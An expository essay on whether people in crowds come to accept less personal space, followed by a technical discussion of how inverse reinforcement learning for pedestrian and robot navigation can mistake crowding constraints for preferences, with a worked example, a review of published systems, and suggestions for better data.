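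## Do people in crowds become comfortable with less space?

A commuter who stands 30 centimetres from a stranger every morning may dislike it as much as on the first day, or may have stopped minding. At a concert, the same person might push forward to get into the thick of the crowd. Short distances in a crowd can therefore mean at least three things:

- Endurance: people want as much distance as ever and put up with less.
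- Adjustment: being in a crowd shortens the distance that people find comfortable.
- Attraction: people want to be close to the others in the crowd.

Studying people who still have some choice about where to stand helps to tell these explanations apart. For example, someone in a full room might be able to choose how far to stand from one particular person. If people merely endure crowds, they should keep their usual distance from that person. If their comfort distance has adjusted, they should stand closer and feel fine. If the crowd attracts them, they should head for its densest part even when there is room at the edge.

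### Choosing a distance in a virtual crowd

Otso Haavisto gave people this kind of choice in a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, *Personal space, crowding and safety in populated social contexts*. The 33 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and visited rectangular rooms that differed in size and in the crowd of human figures inside. In each room, they walked up to one figure and stopped at a comfortable distance for a conversation. They also gave their impressions of the room.

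Haavisto's *VR Crowd Experience Simulator* (2025), a page about the project, reports that when the figures in the crowd stood closer together, participants felt more crowded but also stopped closer to the figure they were approaching. Room size and ceiling height changed how spacious the room felt but not the distance people kept. This differs from both Worchel's and Han's results on room size, which conflict with each other.

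The shorter distances are hard to reconcile with Argyle and Dean's equilibrium theory, which Worchel used to explain why men kept more distance in a small room. According to the theory, people who find an encounter too intimate can compensate by looking away or stepping back. It therefore predicts that people will keep more distance when they get more eye contact. *Equilibrium revisited* tested this prediction by having participants walk towards and around a virtual figure.

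In Haavisto's tightly packed rooms, participants went closer to the figure they were approaching, although the theory suggests that they should have stayed further away. They could not make the strangers near them move, but they could still control their distance from the figure and could have used it to make up for the unwanted closeness.

Haavisto's conclusion that equilibrium theory does not hold in crowds may go too far. The experiment counts against compensation by distance, which is only part of the theory. People can also compensate without moving, as Hall's subway riders did by fixing their eyes on nothing in particular. In a packed room, backing away from one figure can also mean backing into another.

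Haavisto's explanation is that participants partly copied the spacing they saw around them. If everyone else in a room stands close together, keeping a wide gap may seem unfriendly. The shorter distance would then reflect manners as well as comfort, even though the instructions were only about comfort.

The result fits a suggestion by Welsch and colleagues that people would prefer shorter distances in a packed marketplace. (Welsch supervised the thesis.) It can't show whether discomfort would still rise as steeply when others stand closer or farther away than people prefer, because a stop-distance test gives only one distance per room. It does show that people can settle on a shorter distance and still feel crowded, so they can be adjusting to the crowd and enduring it at the same time.

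### Space that people call their own

An experiment with virtual offices comes closer to showing people merely enduring less space. *Differences in office-based personal space perception between British and Korean populations* (Richardson, Jicol and colleagues, 2023) reports that 24 Korean students and other adults were shown offices for 1, 8, 16 or 32 people. After 30 seconds, the office disappeared, and participants adjusted a red circle around their feet until it held all the space they considered theirs. They then rated their satisfaction with their space from 0 to 100.

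The average circle covered about 1.96 square metres (a radius of 79 centimetres) after the single office and 1.68 (a radius of 73 centimetres) after the office for 32, a difference that could be due to chance. People still claimed nearly as much space, but their satisfaction with what they had fell from 72 to 43.

However, the avatars in the fuller offices were no closer to the participant, because the designers kept the space around each worker constant as they added more workers. Satisfaction therefore fell either because there were more people in the room or because the participant was no longer alone. One of the three satisfaction questions also asked whether co-workers were invading the participant's space, a complaint that participants with an office to themselves could not have. Richardson and colleagues also suspect that people associate a bigger share of space with status.

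The circle does not measure comfort distance either, because people may feel that a desk and the floor around it belong to them without minding a colleague who stands there. The result also varies from place to place. A group of 20 British participants claimed more space in a single office than in a shared one, but the number of people sharing made no difference to how much they claimed.

### Does the body show the strain?

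If people only endure short distances, they might show physical signs of stress even when they don't complain. In Evans and Wener's study, rush-hour passengers with close neighbours had more of a stress hormone in their saliva. The evidence from skin conductance is much less clear.

Beermann (2024), in *The Relationship between Pedestrian Density, Walking Speed and Psychological Stress*, put groups of people, mostly strangers, into a box with a floor of one square metre and walls 1.5 metres high. In the first experiment, each group stood in the box for three minutes, and 29 students provided usable data. In the second, each run lasted five minutes, and 64 people provided usable data. Each person also stood in the box alone for one run. After each of these runs, participants rated how unpleasant it had been from 1 to 7.

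| People in the box | Skin conductance, first experiment (microsiemens) | Skin conductance, second experiment (microsiemens) | Rated discomfort, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

In the first experiment, arousal was higher with two people in the box than with four or six, though only the difference between two and six was statistically reliable. Beermann suggests that people in a group of six have some anonymity, which two strangers lack. This is plausible, but the second experiment didn't repeat the pattern. Arousal was lowest with two people and highest with four, and people standing alone were about as aroused as people with five others.

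The order of the runs may explain some of this. Everyone in the second experiment started with two people in the box and finished with four, and arousal was lowest in the first run and highest in the last. Beermann thinks restlessness may have contributed to the high arousal at the end, when some participants were leaving for their next experiment. In the first experiment, people may have been nervous during the run with two because it came first, although that run also came first in the second experiment and had the lowest arousal there.

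The discomfort ratings, which are easier to interpret, stayed level up to four people and rose with six and eight, though even with eight the average was barely above the middle of the scale. People rated sharing the box with three strangers no worse than being in it alone, perhaps because the box was mildly unpleasant anyway, or because they had volunteered and knew they could leave in five minutes. The experiment also had no comfortable distance for comparison, since even two people in such a box can hardly stand a metre apart.

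In the second experiment, skin conductance fell during the runs whether or not people had neighbours, so at least part of the fall probably came from people getting used to the box, the sensors or the experiment rather than to their neighbours.

### Walking in a crowd

Arousal followed density more closely when people were moving. Beermann and Sieben (2023), in *The connection between stress, density, and speed in crowds*, had 4 to 40 people at a time walk in single file around a 15-metre oval. Among the 44 people whose data they analysed, average skin conductance rose from 8.6 microsiemens with 4 people in the oval to 10.9 with 40, when each person had 37 centimetres of path. The average was almost the same with 8 people as with 4, when each person had nearly two metres or more.

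This rise in arousal is more convincing because people in the oval slowed down as it filled up, and slower walking should have lowered their arousal. In a companion experiment, 17 people followed a leader at 1.5-metre intervals, and their skin conductance fell from 6.9 microsiemens at 1.41 metres per second to 4.6 at 0.19.

The walkers may have disliked being so close, but walking 37 centimetres behind somebody also takes concentration to avoid stepping on their heels. Beermann and Sieben didn't ask people how comfortable each run was, so the skin measurements can't separate discomfort from effort.

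*A mobile EEG study on the psychophysiological effects of walking and crowding* found a similar difference between walking and standing. People who walked had higher skin conductance in crowded places than in uncrowded ones, both indoors and outdoors, but the results for people who stood were unclear.

The companion experiment also shows that arousal can be a very poor measure of comfort. When Beermann asked the 17 walkers which speed was the most unpleasant, ten chose the slowest, at which their arousal was lowest. Some found it hard to keep their balance, and some thought it was a waste of time. Nobody chose the fastest speed, although arousal was higher then than at any other speed the leader set.

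Much of what people dislike about crowds may be due to how slowly they move. The University of Tokyo's *How we perceive crowds* (2022) describes an experiment by Jia Xiaolu and colleagues. They had a crowd walk through a narrow space built from cardboard boxes, with an obstacle in front of the exit. They varied the size of the obstacle, tracked everyone's movements and asked people how congested the space felt.

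Walking speed predicted the answers better than density did. In some runs, the density was roughly the same throughout the space, but people near the obstacle moved more slowly and reported more congestion. Jia attributes this to the gap between the speed people want and the speed they can manage. Women and older people felt less constrained, probably because they wanted to walk more slowly.

A person who complains about a crowd may therefore be complaining about having to walk slowly. If so, more space between people would not help them much unless it also let them walk faster.

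The same problem affects an experiment by Dickinson, Gerling and colleagues (2018), reported in *Virtual reality crowd simulation*. Participants carried bottles and cans between three tables while virtual pedestrians streamed past. The researchers used a questionnaire instead of skin conductance because they wanted to measure feelings rather than arousal, and because movement disturbs the skin signal. Participants reported more negative feelings in the densest crowd than in the sparsest. But the task made them cross the stream at least 14 times, which could irritate someone who didn't mind how close the pedestrians were.

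### Can arousal be a sign of interest?

Engelniederhammer, Papastefanou and Xiang (2019), in *Crowding density in urban environment and its effects on emotional responding*, tried to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal. They sent 30 students along four streets in Tsim Sha Tsui, a busy shopping district in Hong Kong. An infrared sensor on each student's chest detected people moving within two metres, and a wristband recorded skin conductance ten times a second. Software then classified the skin responses as aversive, such as fear or stress, or appetitive, such as curiosity.

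When somebody came within two metres, aversive responses became more likely on Nathan Road and Haiphong Road, and appetitive responses became more likely on Nathan Road and Peking Road. Neither changed reliably on Hankow Road. If the software classified the responses correctly, a passing stranger can be unpleasant on one street, interesting on another, and both on a third.

The results warrant some caution because the study tested many combinations of street and time delay, and several of the effects passed only a lenient statistical threshold. Engelniederhammer and colleagues report that the software could distinguish reactions to pleasant pictures and sounds from reactions to unpleasant ones, but they did not ask the students how they felt about the people who came close. Two metres is also a generous boundary on a busy pavement, where many people who cross it stay well out of touching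 distance.

Arousal can still show when a reaction starts, and in the oval it showed that walking in a tight line affects people even as they slow down. To find out whether people want more room, researchers also need to ask them or observe what they do when they have a choice.

### Crowds that people want to be in

The evidence suggests that strangers with no particular bond partly endure having less space and partly adjust to it. They may choose to stand closer than they would in an emptier room, but they still tend to feel crowded. People are more likely to be drawn to being close when they feel that they belong with the crowd.

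Self-categorisation theory could explain why people in crowds might become comfortable with less space. In this theory, people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group, such as fans of a team. People who see those around them as part of "us" should mind closeness less and may even seek it. Novelli, Drury and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdedness Mediates the Effect of Social Identification on Positive Emotion*, cite their own earlier laboratory experiment, in which people chose seats closer to members of their own group than to members of another. The groups were invented for the experiment, so they had no shared history.

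They then looked at real crowds. In July 2002, the DJ Fatboy Slim gave a free concert on the beach in Brighton, England. The organisers had planned for about 65,000 people, but most estimates put the crowd at around 250,000. That meant five people per square metre, which is too dense for everyone to keep more than about half a metre from their nearest neighbour.

Novelli and colleagues questioned 48 people who had attended the event. On average, they were neutral about whether it had been too crowded. Those who identified more strongly with the crowd felt less crowded, and identification accounted for 28% of the variation in how crowded people felt. Feeling crowded went with enjoying the event less among people who identified weakly with the crowd, but there was no clear link among those who identified strongly.

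The respondents answered almost nine years after the concert, and most were fans. Having a wonderful time may also have made them remember the crowd more fondly, and a statistical model that assumed this direction of effect fitted the data too.

A second survey, at a demonstration in London in 2007, is more useful because anyone who disliked being crowded could walk at the side. Novelli and colleagues estimate that there were roughly three people per square metre in the middle of the march, with more room at the edges. Among the 112 demonstrators they questioned, those who identified more with the others placed themselves nearer the middle, and those nearer the middle were happier.

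Both correlations were weak, at about 0.25, and demonstrators' estimates of how central they were agreed only loosely with the researchers' estimates. Demonstrators who go to the middle of a march are willing to be close to others, but they may go there for other reasons, such as friends, noise and the feeling of being part of things.

This problem is greater at the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Density near the Ka'aba, the building at the centre of the Holy Mosque, can reach nine people per square metre, according to the University of Sussex's *The social psychology of the Hajj* (2017). Pilgrims have a religious reason to be there, so their presence is very weak evidence of how much space they like.

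How people feel in a crowd is more informative than how close they stand. In *Social identification moderates the effect of crowd density on safety*, Alnabulsi and Drury (2014) surveyed 1,194 pilgrims at the Holy Mosque. Higher density made pilgrims feel less safe, but this effect was weaker among those who identified with the crowd, and could even reverse. Feeling safe isn't the same as being comfortable, since a pilgrim may trust everyone nearby and still want more room.

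*Explaining effervescence in crowds* (Hopkins, Reicher and colleagues, 2016), a study of a pilgrimage crowd, bears more directly on whether people in crowds want closeness. People who felt that the crowd shared an identity also felt more intimacy with the others in it, and this intimacy partly accounted for the link between shared identity and a better experience. Equilibrium theory can accommodate this result more easily than it can Haavisto's. If people in such a crowd want more intimacy than usual, they have no need to compensate for a close neighbour.

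The same crowd can contain people who want closeness and people who don't. On the beach in Brighton, a devoted fan who was delighted to be there may have stood pressed against somebody who had come reluctantly with friends and wanted more space.

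## When does inverse reinforcement learning mistake a constraint for a preference?

A camera above the Brighton concert could have shown the devoted fan and the reluctant friend pressed together, but not which of them wanted to be there. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits a reward function to such positions. Whether that function describes what people like or how little room they had depends largely on which other actions the program treats as available to them.

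### How maximum-entropy IRL works

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a widely used form of IRL to model how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes. It has four steps:

1. Describe each option by its *features*, which are properties that somebody can measure. For a taxi route, they include the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns.
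2. Give each feature a *weight*, which is positive if people like the feature and negative if they dislike it. The reward of an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Turn the rewards into probabilities. The probability of an option is exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over every option in the choice set.
4. Adjust the weights until the average features that the model predicts match the averages in the recorded behaviour.

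The exponential in the third step makes better options more likely but not certain, so the method allows for people who sometimes choose badly. Options with equal rewards are equally likely.

In the fourth step, the program subtracts the predicted average from the observed one for each weight. It raises the weight on motorway if drivers used more motorway than the model predicts, and lowers it if they used less. The program repeats this until the differences vanish.

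Many probability distributions can match the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. This settles an ambiguity in earlier IRL, where a reward function that gave zero to everything could count as an explanation because it makes every behaviour optimal.

The sum in the third step is taken over the choice set. An option is attractive only in comparison with the others in that sum, so the program needs a list of them. For taxi drivers, a road map shows which turns are possible. Even so, Ziebart and colleagues limited the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, partly to save computing time. Nobody has a comparable map of where a passenger could have stood on a particular train on a particular morning.

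### A stranger and three places to stand

A small example shows how much the choice set matters. Suppose a person can stand 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres from a stranger. The reward is w × distance, and the true w is 2 per metre, so people prefer more room.

When all three spots are free, 9% of people take the nearest, 24% the middle one and 67% the furthest. The average distance is 1.29 metres. A program that fits w to this average gets the correct value, 2.

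If somebody is already standing on the furthest spot, 27% of the people who arrive take the nearest spot and 73% take the middle one. The average distance falls to 0.87 metres, even though their preference for distance has not changed.

A program that treats all three spots as free will get this wrong. Starting from w = 0, it predicts that each spot is equally popular and that the average distance is 1.0 metre. The observed average is lower, so the program reduces w until its prediction matches 0.87 metres, at w = −0.83. A negative w means that people like to be close to strangers.

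A rule can cause the opposite error by barring the nearest spot. The average distance then rises to 1.37 metres, and the same program estimates w at 2.89, which overstates how much people like distance.

| Situation | Average distance | w if the program counts all three spots | w if it counts only the open spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three spots free | 1.29 m | 2 | 2 |
| Furthest spot occupied | 0.87 m | −0.83 | 2 |
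| Nearest spot barred by a rule | 1.37 m | 2.89 | 2 |
| Only the nearest spot free | 0.50 m | Falls without limit | Could be anything |

The last column assumes plenty of observations. With the correct choice set, the program recovers the true value whether the far spot is occupied or the near one is barred. A constraint that the program models correctly therefore causes no bias.

People's choices reveal less about w when they have fewer options. After 100 choices among three spots, the standard error of w is about 0.31. After 100 choices between the two nearer spots, it is about 0.45, so a researcher would need more than twice as many observations for the same precision. When only one spot is open, everyone takes it regardless of preference, so even a million observations provide no information about w.

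The program with the wrong choice set does worst in this case. Everyone passes up two spots that it treats as free, so no liking for closeness is strong enough to explain the data, and w keeps falling. The program therefore infers the strongest preferences from the most constrained passengers, whose positions give no evidence of what they prefer.

With w at −0.83, the model predicts that 21% of people will stand on the furthest spot, but nobody does, so a careful researcher might notice that something is wrong. But a more flexible model would remove this warning sign. If it can give each spot its own reward, it can fit the choices almost perfectly by giving the furthest spot a very low one. The researcher would then conclude that people like to stand a metre from strangers and hate to stand any further away.

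Some constraints need a different correction. At the loud party in Sydney, people could stand where they liked, but distance made it harder to hear. Suppose that each extra metre adds 2 in comfort, as before, and subtracts 3 in lost conversation. A program with the correct choice set will infer a w of −1. That value fairly summarises what people want at the party, but it doesn't measure how distance affects their comfort. The program can separate the effects of comfort and hearing only if noise is one of its features.

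### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error in general in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In one of their examples, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because he has not noticed the cheaper packet next to it. A robot that assumes he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging and paying more. Similarly, commuters may stand by the doors because they haven't seen the free space further down the carriage.

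Freedman and colleagues classify the errors by two criteria. The first is whether the set of options the robot assumes is too small, too large, or a mixture of both. The second is whether the best option across both sets was actually open to the person. Class names begin with A if it was and B if it was not.

The experiments compared the classes in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person showed the robot the best path in the person's own choice set. The robot then inferred how the person felt about lava and the time the journey took, once with the correct choice set and once with a wrong one. Each class had 24 runs, with choice sets drawn at random.

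*Regret* is how much true reward the robot loses by planning with what it inferred from the wrong set instead of the right one. If regret is negative, the robot got more true reward by using the wrong set.

| Class | Set the robot assumes | Was the best option open? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some options missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
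| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some options missing, others added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. The average for B3 is high because a few runs had very high regret. The worst run in B3 had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst in B2.

In the three-spot example, the barred near spot is a case of A2, because the best spot, the far one, is still open and the program only counts a worse spot that isn't. The occupied far spot is a case of B2, because the best spot is taken. B3 occurs when the far spot is occupied and the program also leaves out the near one. The person can then choose only between the near and middle spots, while the program compares the middle and far ones. If the person stands in the middle, the program infers that they prefer to be closer, when they actually prefer to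 be farther away.

Freedman and colleagues say that a complete reversal like this can't happen in B2 if the person has more than one option. Their simulated person always picks the best option, so any set of two or more also contains something worse for the robot to compare it with. The three-spot example still reverses because real people are less consistent, and 27% of them take the nearest spot. A passenger with only one patch of floor to stand on doesn't meet the condition.

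B2's average regret of 0.228 is less than two standard errors from zero, so the random runs are weak evidence that this class does harm. A fifth world gives a clearer case. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, but the robot also counted, among the person's options, a path that avoids the lava and ends elsewhere. The person therefore walked through lava, the robot misjudged what the person wanted, and the regret was 0.666. People on a crowded train likewise accept something unpleasant because the better option isn't open to them.

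### Why the errors from crowding do not cancel

Wrong choice sets do no harm on average under certain conditions. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if two things are true:

- The person would make the same choice from either set.
- Each pair of sets is as likely as its mirror image, in which the person has the set that the robot assumed and the robot assumes the set that the person had.

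The proof pairs each case with its mirror image, which is equally likely. The person makes the same choice in both, so whatever the robot loses in one it gains in the other. This is why the figures for A1 and A2 are exact opposites.

Crowding breaks both conditions. People's choices differ between the two sets, because many of those standing a metre from a stranger would have taken a spot further away if one had been free. The mistakes also all go in one direction, because a program that doesn't account for the crowd always counts full places as available and never leaves out empty ones. Most of the places it wrongly counts have more room, so nearly every observation pushes the estimate towards a preference for closeness.

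Adding observations made under an opposing constraint does not reliably correct the error. Suppose that half the observations come from days when the far spot is occupied and half from days when a rule bars the near one. The average distance is then 1.12 metres, and a program that treats all three spots as available infers a w of 0.71, which has the right sign but is barely a third of the true value. Inferences from a recording of a busy platform in 2020, with both a crowd and a distancing rule, could be wrong in the same way.

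Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should let the robot assume a large choice set, since this makes the harmless A2 more likely and the disastrous B3 less likely. I doubt this is good advice for crowds. A crowd usually takes away the roomy option that people would have liked best, so assuming a large set leads to B2 rather than A2.

Assuming too large a choice set also removes a way to detect the error. If a person does something outside the robot's assumed choice set, the robot can detect that the set is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. A robot that treats a full carriage as an empty one will never detect its error this way, because people could do anything in an empty carriage that they can do in a full one.

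### Early systems trained on pedestrians

Systems that learn from pedestrians choose among whole paths rather than single spots, and they usually represent other people as features. Giving a very low reward to a path that runs through someone has much the same effect as removing that path from the choice set. A system given everyone's position can therefore account for much of the effect of density.

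An inverse reinforcement learning program has to include all of a person's neighbours. Someone standing midway between two strangers who are a metre apart is half a metre from each, and can't move away from one without approaching the other. If the program includes both strangers, it can infer that this was the best place available between them, but if it includes only one, it will infer that the person had room to move away and didn't.

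*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) models both neighbours and walls. Its features include travel time, speed, acceleration, and distance to every other person and to the nearest obstacle. The penalty for closeness grows with 1/distance², so it becomes very large when two people are about to collide. Other features cover which side people pass on and whether they walk through the middle of a group.

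One of the two datasets covers an hour in a test area of about 11 by 8 metres, where four people read newspaper articles at numbered places and all walked to the next place at a signal. The density was only about 0.05 people per square metre, so crowding can hardly have forced them close together. The task did bring them close, because their routes crossed, but the model accounts for where each person was going. The other dataset covers 12 minutes at a hotel entrance, in scenes of three to five people.

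The model leaves out noise, distancing rules and whether people could leave. These omissions probably mattered little in the test area, but they would matter on a packed train. The model also assumes that people cooperate so that everyone reaches their target as comfortably as possible. Kretzschmar and colleagues say that this assumption fails in an evacuation, where people look after themselves. A model of an evacuation that kept the assumption could mistake pushing towards an exit for a comfortable way to walk.

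In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate* (2018), Fahad, Chen and Guo used a far larger dataset from a business centre in Osaka and replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They chose a part of the building with few fixed obstacles to study how pedestrians react to each other. This is a sensible way to deal with walls, since the model doesn't need to include a constraint that is absent from the data.

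Their features describe the neighbours within about five metres, including how many there are, and the pedestrian's distance from the goal. These features are too coarse to identify a comfort distance, because they record only whether anybody is in each of ten zones around the pedestrian, and the inner zones reach from the pedestrian out to about three metres. A stranger half a metre away and one two and a half metres away can therefore give the network the same input. The highest density category starts at five neighbours, which within a five-metre radius is fewer than 0.1 people per square metre, so a quiet concourse and a crush fall into the same category.

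### Recent systems

According to *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026), researchers increasingly train robots on recordings of real people instead of writing rules by hand. Recent IRL systems predict paths better than many older methods, but most model no more constraints than Kretzschmar and colleagues did.

Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot on recordings of students on a university campus. The model has features for the direction of the goal and the risk of colliding with people nearby, but none for companions, noise or rules. They removed inaccessible areas from the data, along with any paths on which people collided.

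This robot did not learn a preference for closeness, and it came within 1.2 metres of people less often than the real pedestrians did. Baghi and Dudek think the difference may arise because real pedestrians often walk in groups, which account for many of the close distances, while the robot walked alone and learned mainly to avoid collisions. Leaving out a reason for closeness therefore doesn't always produce a false preference for it. The result also depends on the model's features, and features that measure collision risk can capture little of any preference for company.

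*Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* (Gonon and Billard, 2023) uses data from a shopping-mall corridor, but its model has no term for walls. In a narrow corridor, two people may pass half a metre apart because neither has room to move further away. A model without walls treats wider paths as available, so it can wrongly attribute the close pass to the pedestrians' preferences.

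The model has four features: effort, departure from the speed and direction a person wants, distance between people, and expected collisions. Gonon and Billard fitted two versions of it. The weight on distance was about a twentieth of the weight on expected collisions in one version and about a seventh in the other.

The model has no terms for walls or companions, so walls and friends walking side by side could both have lowered the weight on distance. The collision feature also accounts for some of the behavior that distance would otherwise explain. We can't tell from the published weights how much each of these contributed, so the low weight isn't proof that people hardly mind being close.

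The method for estimating the speed a person wants is more worrying for crowds. It takes the speed at which the person walked most often, leaving out anything below 0.3 metres per second. The model treats anyone moving more slowly than that as wanting to stand still. This is reasonable in a corridor where people walk freely. But in the fullest of Seyfried's single-file runs, people shuffled along at 0.17 metres per second because there was no room to go faster, and the model would treat most of them as not wanting to move. It would therefore leave out the frustration that Jia found in crowds, where people can't walk as fast as they would like.

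Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, recorded a busy campus intersection between classes. Their features are the distance to the goal, the distance to other people and the effort of changing course. They leave the surroundings and social context to future work.

The method gives each person separate weights, since some people are more cautious than others. This is realistic, but it also means that a constraint on one person can look like a personal preference. If one student is hemmed in against a wall and another has open space, a model that doesn't include walls may assign the first student a lower weight for keeping distance.

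The data are a poor guide to comfort for two further reasons. Chandra and colleagues removed everyone who was standing still, which would include anyone who had stopped because the way was blocked. They also combined 20 individual paths, five from each direction, into 500 scenes of three people. With so few paths, many of the people in a scene probably did not cross the intersection at the same time, in which case they did not choose the distances between them.

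*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) models how visitors move through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, but leaves out the other visitors. The model was trained on 18 recorded paths, and its features are the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's own position. If a crowd in front of a popular vase keeps people away from it, the model can only represent this as less interest in the vase. Rusu and colleagues wanted to learn which exhibits attract people, not how much room they like, but a crowd can distort either estimate.

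They do check one finding against behaviour. The model suggests that the appeal of some exhibits depends on how close the visitor is to other exhibits, and they compare this with how often the same visitors came close to both. This is a useful test of whether the pattern is in the data, but it can't show whether the visitors were following their interests or going where there was space.

| System | Neighbours | Walls and obstacles | Goals |
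|---|---|---|---|
| Kretzschmar and colleagues | Distance, passing side, groups | Distance to the nearest one | Target position |
| Fahad and colleagues | Zones, speed, number nearby | Few in the chosen area | Distance to goal |
| Baghi and Dudek | Collision risk | Inaccessible areas removed | Direction of goal |
| Gonon and Billard | Distance, expected collisions | Not modelled | Desired speed and direction |
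| Chandra and colleagues | Distance | Not modelled | Distance to goal |
| Rusu and colleagues | Not modelled | Own position only | Distance to exhibits |

None of the six includes the noise level, an enforced distance or whether people were free to leave.

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that learns from images and the shape of the scene as well as from people's movements, and predicts how rewarding each place is. Such a network can take walls into account without a hand-written feature for them. But it could also assign a high reward to the middle of a narrow corridor because people walk there, even if they have no room to walk anywhere else.

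Some systems labelled "IRL" do not infer what people want. In *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura (2026) fix the reward in advance as a measure of how far a predicted path is from the pedestrian's actual path. Their system can therefore learn that people in a crowd walk close together without attributing this to a preference, but a robot can't use it to learn how much room people would like.

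### Why accurate predictions do not settle the matter

Researchers usually judge these systems by how closely the predicted paths match recorded ones, but a system that has inferred a false preference can pass this test. In the three-spot example, the program that infers a w of −0.83 predicts the average distance perfectly, and will keep doing so as long as somebody is standing on the furthest spot.

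The error appears when that person leaves. The program still predicts an average of 0.87 metres, but people now stand 1.29 metres away on average. A robot that uses the learned reward to choose its own position will do worse still, because it will always pick the spot with the highest reward. That spot is half a metre from the stranger, where only 9% of people would choose to stand.

Asking people whether the paths look natural doesn't solve the problem either. Kretzschmar and colleagues showed ten people animations of real and computed paths, and they mistook 68% of the new model's paths for human ones. They were judging whether people walk that way, and people do walk close together when they have to, so a path can look human without showing what distance people prefer.

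Testing a system somewhere new is more demanding. Gonon and Billard trained their model in the mall corridor and tested it on a university campus, where it predicted people's positions better than a model in which each person keeps walking at a constant velocity. This suggests that it had learned something about walking that holds outside the corridor. But the accuracy of such predictions depends mostly on where people are heading and how smoothly they walk, so a model could predict positions well and still be wrong about how much room people want.

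## What data would separate comfort from constraint?

To distinguish people who like closeness from people who have no room, researchers need situations where the two groups would behave differently, such as when a seat is free further away or an emptier train is due in a few minutes.

### Moments when people had room to move

One approach is to estimate comfort distance only from moments when people could have moved further apart. For people standing still, density is a rough guide to whether they could. The largest distance any volunteer wanted in one stop-distance study was 158 centimetres, and by the triangular-grid formula everyone can have that much only below about 0.46 people per square metre. The limit for walkers must be far lower, since the volunteers in Navarra could barely stay one metre apart at 0.16 people per square metre.

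The way people walk might be a more direct test. *Unraveling human crowd dynamics through the foot tracking of pedestrians* describes an experiment in which a camera under a glass floor filmed the feet of up to 120 people. The results fell into free, slow-moving and jammed regimes. People probably have some choice of path when they walk freely but very little in a jam.

Observations from more crowded places still carry some information. If a passenger stands 60 centimetres from a stranger because the carriage allows no more, her comfort distance is probably at least 60 centimetres, but it could be twice that. Statisticians call an observation *censored* when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit.

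Discarding the censored observations can make the error worse. Suppose ten people want distances from 0.6 to 1.5 metres, in steps of 0.1, which average 1.05 metres, but the room allows no more than one metre. The five who want more all stand at one metre, and the average falls to 0.90. If a researcher drops everyone who stands at the limit, only the four people who want the least room remain, and the average falls to 0.75. It is better to keep the six people at the limit and record them as wanting at least one metre. Researchers should also choose which moments to analyse by how much room was available, not by how much of it each person used.

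*Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* reports that, across three datasets, pedestrians came within 30 centimetres of a robot less often than of the people near it. The difference shrank as crowds grew denser, apparently because people could no longer keep the extra clearance. A researcher with only the densest recordings might conclude that people treat a robot much like anybody else.

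Data on what people do when they get more space is especially useful. Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas (2023), in *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes*, analysed recordings of two groups walking towards each other along a corridor. The walkers formed lanes, which packed them closely together, and spread out again once the groups had passed. The same people kept two different distances within seconds, and the larger one is the better guide to what they like. Even the larger distance may be shorter than they would prefer, since Hirschauer's lift riders moved apart slowly and not very far.

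### Who is left in the crowd?

Recordings from quiet periods can also mislead, because people choose when to travel (*self-selection*), and those present may differ from those who travel at busy times. People who hate crowds can take an earlier train, and Yap, Wong and Cats (2023) note in *Public transport crowding valuation in a post-pandemic era* that crowding can drive travellers away from public transport altogether. A rush-hour recording therefore over-represents people who tolerate closeness, and a midday recording may include many who are avoiding the rush.

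A survey in Krakow shows how hard self-selection is to rule out. In *Should I stay or should I board?*, Drabicki, Cats and colleagues asked 377 people at bus and tram stops whether they would board an overcrowded vehicle or wait for a less crowded one. About 30% of those who used the route at least twice a week said they would board at once, compared with 18% of those who used it less often. Frequent riders may have grown used to crowds, or the people who minded crowds most may have stopped riding often. The difference could also be chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, journey time and whether people had to arrive on time.

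### Comparing spacing with chance

Even where there is plenty of room, two strangers may end up close together by accident, for example because they are heading for the same door. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, compared real spacing with the spacing of people who could not have reacted to each other. They used the *pair distribution function*, which physicists use to describe how particles arrange themselves:

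- g(r) = how often two people who are present together are r metres apart ÷ how often two people who were never present together would be r metres apart

The researchers found the second frequency by shuffling the times in each recording but leaving the positions alone. A woman who crossed the street at the start might then appear at the same time as a man who crossed near the end. They could not have influenced each other, although both walked around the same obstacles.

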